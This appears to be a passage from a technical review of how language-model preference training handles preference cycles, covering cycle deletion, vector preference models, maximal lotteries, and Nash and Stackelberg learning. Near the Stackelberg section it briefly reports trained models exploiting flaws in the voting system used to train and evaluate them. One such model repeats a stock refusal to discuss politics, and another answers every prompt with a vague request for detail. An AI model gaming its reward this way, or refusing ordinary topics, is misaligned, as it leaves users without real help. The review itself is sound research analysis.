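HodgeRank keeps every verdict and uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best match them. When a judge compares every pair and rarely declares a tie, these scores are nearly proportional to wins minus losses. TCR's training setup then rescales the rewards within each group, so HodgeRank and plain win rates should produce almost the same rewards. Yet their results differ by 0.9 points, so a gap of about a point may not reflect a real difference between methods.

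Other results are more favourable to TCR. It beat plain win rates by 0.8 to 1.7 points with each of four sets of judging instructions. On the first turn of MT-Bench conversations, it scored 8.06 out of 10 against 7.58, with deviations of about 0.1. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and a different training algorithm, it again scored higher on MT-Bench (7.46 against 6.89), but not on a writing benchmark (8.37 against 8.39).

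### Merging several judges

*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces GED, which first adds up several judges' verdicts on each pair and weights each arrow by the winner's margin. It then looks for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal breaks every cycle, using the same kind of shortcut as TCR. Finally, it ranks the responses by how many others each can reach by following the remaining arrows.

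Among the 100 people in the dog example, A beats B by 30 votes, B beats C by 60, and C beats A by 10. Deleting the weakest arrow, C over A, gives the ranking A, B, C, which contradicts only the narrowest majority. The Bradley-Terry fit put B first and contradicted two majorities.

Hu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true preferences with high probability if there are enough judges. The proof assumes that each judge's verdicts are independent random distortions of the same acyclic preferences, with a flip rate below one half. With ten ranked responses and a flip rate of 20%, the proof's bound gives no guarantee with fewer than about 100 judges. Language models may also share biases, which would violate the independence assumption.

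The experiments used three small judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters to choose among ten responses that Qwen2-72B wrote to each question. These are the average scores of the chosen responses across five benchmarks:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three judges | 53.7 |
| Merged verdicts, no deletion | 54.9 |
| Merged verdicts, with deletion | 56.1 |

Merging and deletion each added a little over a point. Deletion helped on all five benchmarks and raised the average by 0.9 to 2.0 points for each of four judges working alone. This consistency is encouraging, but the paper gives no standard deviations.

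In another test, Hu and colleagues used GED to select training responses for Llama-2-7B. The model trained on these responses scored 67.2 on a reward model, compared with 66.7 when they chose the longest responses and 66.1 when they chose at random. This test did not separate the effect of deletion from that of merging.

### Objections and replies

Deleting cycles cannot remove a judge's consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer response, because such a bias creates no cycles. Developers could correct for length separately and then delete cycles.

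Deletion can also make a bias worse. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words and accuracy scores of 8, 7.4, 6.8 and 6.2. The judge picks the more accurate response if the scores differ by more than 1.5 points, and the longer one otherwise. The longer response then wins every comparison except one, because A beats D. This is the same pattern as in the ranking with one slip, but with the order reversed. The smallest deletion removes "A beats D", the only verdict based on accuracy, and ranks D first even though it is the longest and least accurate response.

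Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest three ways to avoid deleting valid preferences when cycles are genuine: weighting verdicts by the judge's confidence, consulting several judges, and checking whether the same kind of cycle recurs across prompts. They leave all three to future work.

Deletion may also treat minority views as errors. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, a Bradley-Terry model that fits this rate scores A higher than B by log 4, about 1.39. A filter that discards dissenting labels whenever they complete a cycle makes the raters look closer to unanimous, which widens this gap in scores. The filter can also delete a majority view. In the dog example, 55% of raters preferred C to A.

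In defence of deletion, Yu and colleagues, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all filtered language models' verdicts, not people's votes. Standard training isn't neutral either. Halpern and colleagues point out that average win rates favour broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate. Unlike deletion, though, average win rates still count every dissenting vote.

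The concern applies to some large datasets that include human labels. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* keeps pairs whose labels agree with a trusted reward model and with either a second reward model or LLM judges. Labels that all agree with one model's scores cannot form a cycle, so this filter removes cycles whatever their cause. The paper estimates that about a quarter of its pairs involve more subjective, contentious tasks, and that cycles and conflicting labels are concentrated among those pairs.

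A lower cycle rate also results partly from the filtering itself. TCR's remaining verdicts contain no cycles by construction. ELSPR's result is more informative because Yu and colleagues tested the trained judges on new responses and found that random deletion did not have the same effect. But those judges were trained on labels that the filter had already made consistent, and a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

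Comparing the final rankings with human judgments avoids this problem. Gupta and Kumar made this comparison for eight summarisation systems and four LLM judges, using an exact method to find the smallest deletion. Compared with ranking by win rate, deletion improved agreement with the human ranking for one judge and reduced it for another, by a single pair of systems in each case, and made no difference for the other two. For each judge, Bradley-Terry scores and win rates agreed equally well with the human ranking, as expected if both rank by average wins. Gupta and Kumar conclude that cycles are more useful for finding documents that need human review than for correcting rankings.

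## Training methods that represent cycles

A model can represent a cycle if it predicts the winner of each comparison directly, without first reducing each response to a score. Researchers have built such models, which fit cycles well. It is harder to decide what a language model should learn to say when no response beats all the others.

### Giving each response a vector

The most direct way to represent cycles is to train a model that takes two responses together as input and predicts which one wins. It can learn any set of win rates, including ones that form a cycle. But the number of comparisons grows quadratically with the number of responses, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first in the input.

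Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their General Preference Model. It reads each response separately and gives it a vector, which is a list of numbers. In two dimensions, if A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the log-odds that A beats B are

s(A beats B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

This product is skew-symmetric, which means swapping A and B changes only its sign. If the model gives A a 70% chance of beating B, it gives B a 30% chance of beating A, whichever is listed first.

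The product also equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together, times the sine of the angle from A to B. A therefore beats any response whose vector lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. To make a cycle, we can space three vectors of length 1 evenly around a circle:

| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| C | 240° | (−0.50, −0.87) |

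For A against B, the formula gives 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.50) = 0.87. B against C and C against A also give 0.87, so each response beats the next 70% of the time. The full model multiplies this value by a scale that depends on the prompt. A scale of 0.8 gives log-odds of log 2, which produces the two-thirds cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every vector has 1 as its second number, so the product becomes a₁ − b₁, an ordinary difference in scores. Adding pairs of dimensions lets the model represent more complicated patterns, and Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k dimensions are enough to represent any set of log-odds among k responses.

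### Adding an ordinary score

Two-dimensional vectors can represent a preference cycle, but they can't also represent a response that beats every member of that cycle. The vectors of all the responses it beats must lie within half a turn of its own vector in one direction, and the vectors in a cycle spread all the way around the origin.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* therefore adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

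s(A beats B) = r(A) − r(B) + (skew-symmetric product of A's and B's vectors).

The vector product has a limited size, so a response with a high enough score beats everything in the cycle. The paper also argues that a vector model with any fixed number of dimensions must fail on some cycles of this kind. Its proof places a copy of the same cycle in every pair of dimensions, which leaves no dimensions for a winner. But with four or more dimensions, one pair can hold the cycle and another the winner. The hybrid makes an overall winner easier to learn, but the proof does not show that vectors alone cannot learn one.

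The formula resembles the first section's split into a score part and a loop part, but the learned parts don't separate ranking from cycles as cleanly. The vector product is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained hybrid they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector part also encoded some of the ranking. Its size therefore doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

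### Cycles made by switching criteria

Both teams built cycles from GPT-4's grades on the four UltraFeedback criteria to test whether their models could learn them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, response A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. On honesty alone, the ranking is C, A, B. The cycle appears only because the researchers compared B and C on helpfulness instead.

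The General Preference Model paper uses four datasets built to contain preference cycles, with 216 to 363 examples each, and trains on them for 50 passes. The General Preference Model reached 100% accuracy on all four, and a Bradley-Terry model reached between 50% and 63%. A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can correctly predict at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. Its best result is therefore close to the maximum of 67%, though the paper compares its performance to random guessing.

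*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* added a fourth response that beat the other three on the chosen criteria. The hybrid and vector models first learned to pick this winner, which brought accuracy to about 75%. The hybrid and the four-dimensional vector model then learned the cycle, but the two-dimensional vector model failed to. The hybrid learned the winner faster than the four-dimensional vector model and ended with higher accuracy.

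These results show that the models can fit cycles, not that annotators produce them.

Zhang and colleagues also give examples meant to show that cycles occur without a change of criteria. In one, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi. A beats B because A is more accurate, "some evaluators" prefer B to C because B describes the right institution, and "others" prefer C to A because C is more thorough. Both the evaluators and their reasons change from pair to pair. C also has the highest total grade, with 17 out of 20, compared with 14 for A and 13 for B.

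### Results on ordinary data

On general preference data, the gains are much smaller. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2. The table shows the best result for each kind:

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
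| Hybrid | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The paper highlights the hybrid's lead on prompts with several equally good answers. Scores on that part of the test rise in steps of 0.98 points, which implies about 102 prompts, so the hybrid leads the best alternative by one prompt with either base model. Small design changes also moved the overall averages by as much as the hybrid's lead. For instance, removing the limit on vector length raised one version of the larger hybrid from 70.7% to 71.3%.

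RewardBench 2 marks responses as right or wrong, so its answer key contains no cycles, and a model that gives each response a single score could in principle match it perfectly. If a model that can represent cycles does better there, the reason may be that it has more parameters or is easier to train. Zhang and colleagues reported a larger advantage on the original RewardBench, where the General Preference Model beat Bradley-Terry by 82.3% to 74.9% with Gemma 2B. In the hybrid paper's repeat of that comparison, the lead was only 81.0% to 79.8%, mainly because its Bradley-Terry model scored about five points higher.

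Better preference predictions matter mainly because developers use them to train language models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* used each preference model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. The figures are win rates after the last round, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for response length.

| Preference model | AlpacaEval (2B) | AlpacaEval (8B) | Arena-Hard (2B) | Arena-Hard (8B) |
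|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| General Preference Model | 40.3 | 41.1 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| Hybrid | 43.0 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Hybrid with changing weights | 44.8 | 41.9 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

The hybrid had a clear lead with the smaller 2B preference model, but most of that lead disappeared with the larger 8B model. Results on MT-Bench were mixed.

In the first round, the schedule in the last row gives the score part twice its normal weight and the vector part no weight. By the third round, the score part still has 1.58 times its normal weight and the vector part only 0.42 times. A reversed schedule, which gave the vector part more weight, cut the AlpacaEval win rate with the larger preference model to 38.7%. The best results came from training that relied mostly on the ordinary score, so it is doubtful that representing cycles caused the improvement.

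In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, models trained for three rounds with the General Preference Model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval than those trained with Bradley-Terry scores in all four comparisons judged by GPT-4-Turbo. But they also wrote longer responses, and their length-corrected win rates were lower in all four.

### Maximal lotteries

Even when a cycle is predicted correctly, the language model still needs a way to choose a response. It can choose at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats its choice on average. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to work by Kreweras in the 1960s and Fishburn in the 1980s.

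The lottery depends on the margin between each pair of responses, which is the share of people who prefer one minus the share who prefer the other. If we draw one response from the lottery and one from any other distribution, the average margin must not favour the other distribution.

In the two-thirds cycle, every margin is one third, and the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of 1/3. Against a rival that always answers A, the lottery wins when it draws C, loses by the same margin when it draws B, and ties when it draws A. With any other probabilities, some rival could beat the lottery on average. If A were more likely than B, for instance, a rival that always answered C would win more often than it lost, because C beats A and loses to B.

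The family dog example from earlier sections has an uneven cycle. A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 60, and C beats A by 10. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

| Response | Raters who rank it first | Bradley-Terry rank | Probability in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honesty) | 45% | Second | 60% |
| B (comfort) | 35% | First | 10% |
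| C (religion) | 20% | Third | 30% |

Against a rival that always answers A, the lottery picks B 10% of the time and loses by 30 points, and picks C 30% of the time and wins by 10. The expected loss and gain cancel out, as they do against rivals that always answer B or C.

The Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first because B has the highest average win rate, but the lottery gives B the lowest probability because B loses to A, which has the highest probability.

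If one response beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it, even if the others form a cycle, as in the four-response example in the first section. Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the lottery mixes responses if and only if no response beats all the others.

### Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), from Google DeepMind, applied this idea to training language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with an earlier version for reinforcement learning in general.

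Nash learning treats training as a game between two language models. Each answers the same prompt, and a preference model predicts which answer people would prefer. The goal is a model π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. For a single prompt with a finite set of responses, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery. In practice, each player's objective also includes a penalty for diverging from the starting model. The penalty moves the solution away from the exact lottery but guarantees that there is only one solution.

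Simple self-play can keep moving around a cycle without settling, much like the repeated training in the previous section. The convergence guarantees for the training methods in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* apply only to the average of the models from all rounds. The Nash paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains against a blend of the current model and the starting one. The paper proves that the final model itself converges to the equilibrium when the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately. It then tests neural network versions on text summarisation.

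A theoretical argument for maximal lotteries also exists that doesn't depend on cycles. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Gölz and colleagues, which assumes that each person's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and that people make Bradley-Terry choices whose reliability increases with a number η. When η is large, the best possible average satisfaction is at most about η/2 times what the lottery achieves. No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For a model that fully optimises a Bradley-Terry reward, the worst-case ratio is at least about η, twice the lottery's bound. The difference on real data could be much smaller than in these worst cases.

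### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object that random answers are undesirable where users need consistency. In their alternative, one player, the Leader, answers first, and the other, the Follower, sees that answer and tries to give a better one. The Leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on.

In the dog example, the Follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A. The Leader's best choice is A, because it loses to its strongest rival by only 10 points, while B loses by 30 and C by 60. Neither player has to choose at random.

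The Follower is also useful when a user rejects the first answer. Suppose the user belongs to the comfort group and wants B. The maximal lottery gives B 10% of the time, so three independent draws include it 27% of the time. The Leader and Follower give A, then C, then B, so this user always gets B by the third answer.

Pásztor and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They trained five reward models on the HelpSteer2 ratings, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and used each model's scores as a vote on each pair of responses. For complexity and verbosity, lower ratings counted as better. With 20 responses per prompt, the votes contained at least one cycle for 57% of prompts. Like the cycles from UltraFeedback, these come from how the researchers combined criteria, not from annotators' direct comparisons.

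The table shows how often the vote favoured the model in each row:

| Model | Against the starting model | Against score-based training | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 72% | 61% | – |
| Leader | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| Follower, after seeing the Leader's answer | 80% | 66% | 59% |

The Leader is no better than Nash-MD, so the improvement comes from the second answer. Asking for a second answer is not enough by itself, because when Nash-MD revised its own answers, the new version won the vote only 49% of the time, compared with 61% for the trained Follower.

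The same voting system was used to train the models and evaluate the results, so a model could win by exploiting flaws in that system. The score-based model did well on brevity and simplicity but beat the starting model on helpfulness only 32% of the time, and it ended up repeating a stock refusal to discuss politics. In one Stackelberg run, a larger model answered every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more detail.

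In a larger test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 9%. The Leader reached 35% and the Follower 45%, compared with 33% for a DPO model trained from the same starting model on different feedback. But on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow exact instructions, the Follower scored 62%, below the starting model's 67% and the DPO model's 75%. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of handling cycles.

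### Why preserve a cycle?

A cycle can reflect disagreement that is lost when each answer gets a single score. If the three groups in the dog example are equally large, a Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C the same score, as it would if nobody cared which answer the parent received. A model that compares answers in pairs preserves the two-thirds majority in each pair.

Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can also preserve minority preferences in a language model's output, whereas fully optimising a reward tends to produce a single response. This is true of a Condorcet cycle, but minorities do not necessarily get a proportional share. In the uneven dog example, the comfort group makes up 35% of people and gets its favourite 10% of the time, while the smaller religion group gets its favourite 30% of the time. If 80% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 20% rank them C, B, A, there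 is no cycle and the lottery always gives A.

Another objection is that these models preserve noise as well as disagreement. A model flexible enough to fit any cycle can fit one caused by an annotator's mistakes, while an ordinary score cannot. Small errors can also change the lottery a lot. Suppose A beats B with 65% of the votes, B beats C with 80%, and A beats C with 51%. The lottery then always picks A. If a sampling error makes C appear to beat A with 51%, the lottery picks A 65% of the time, B 2% and C 33%, even though C loses heavily to B.

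More labels on close pairs would make such errors rarer, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the jump smaller. Errors among weaker responses do no harm if some other response still beats them all. But none of these methods distinguishes a cycle caused by disagreement from one caused by a consistent quirk of the judge.

A random mixture may also satisfy nobody. With three equal groups, each parent gets their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) defends lotteries on the ground that they mix responses only when opinion is divided. Halpern and colleagues add that sampling from several policies can keep a model from repeating the same few responses, which is particularly useful in creative work. Variety is a weaker reason to randomize advice to a grieving family.

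Sometimes a better response makes the mixture unnecessary. Suppose a fourth answer tells the child plainly that Rex died, says he isn't in pain, and invites the family to talk about what they believe. If every group ranks it second, it beats A with 55% of the votes, B with 65% and C with 80%, and the lottery always chooses it. A Bradley-Terry score would also put it first, so the training method doesn't need to represent the cycle in this case.

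### Separate rewards and clarifying questions

If a cycle comes from pooling people with different values, training a separate reward model for each group may keep more of the information. In the dog example, each group has a consistent ranking that an ordinary score can represent. With separate models, a parent who cares most about religion would get C every time instead of 30% of the time.

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to represent preference cycles. Developers can group annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices and train a reward model for each group. They can also fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the pooled win rates. The system can then show several answers, write a consensus answer, or choose the reward model that best matches a user's stated preferences. Other methods learn a reward for each user from a few comparisons,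 although this may reinforce users' existing views and narrow the information they see.

For an ambiguous prompt, the reward should depend on the context. If people are equally likely to mean Mercury the planet, the metal or the god, a lottery over the three answers picks the right one only a third of the time. Asking "Which Mercury do you mean?" resolves the cycle but takes one extra turn.

Maximal lotteries use only pairwise win rates, so they work on datasets that don't identify the raters. Group rewards usually require several judgments from each person, and the system has to know which group a user belongs to. Group rewards also don't help when a single judge's preferences are cyclic. If everyone followed Tversky's rule with the same threshold, each group would have the same cycle as the whole population.
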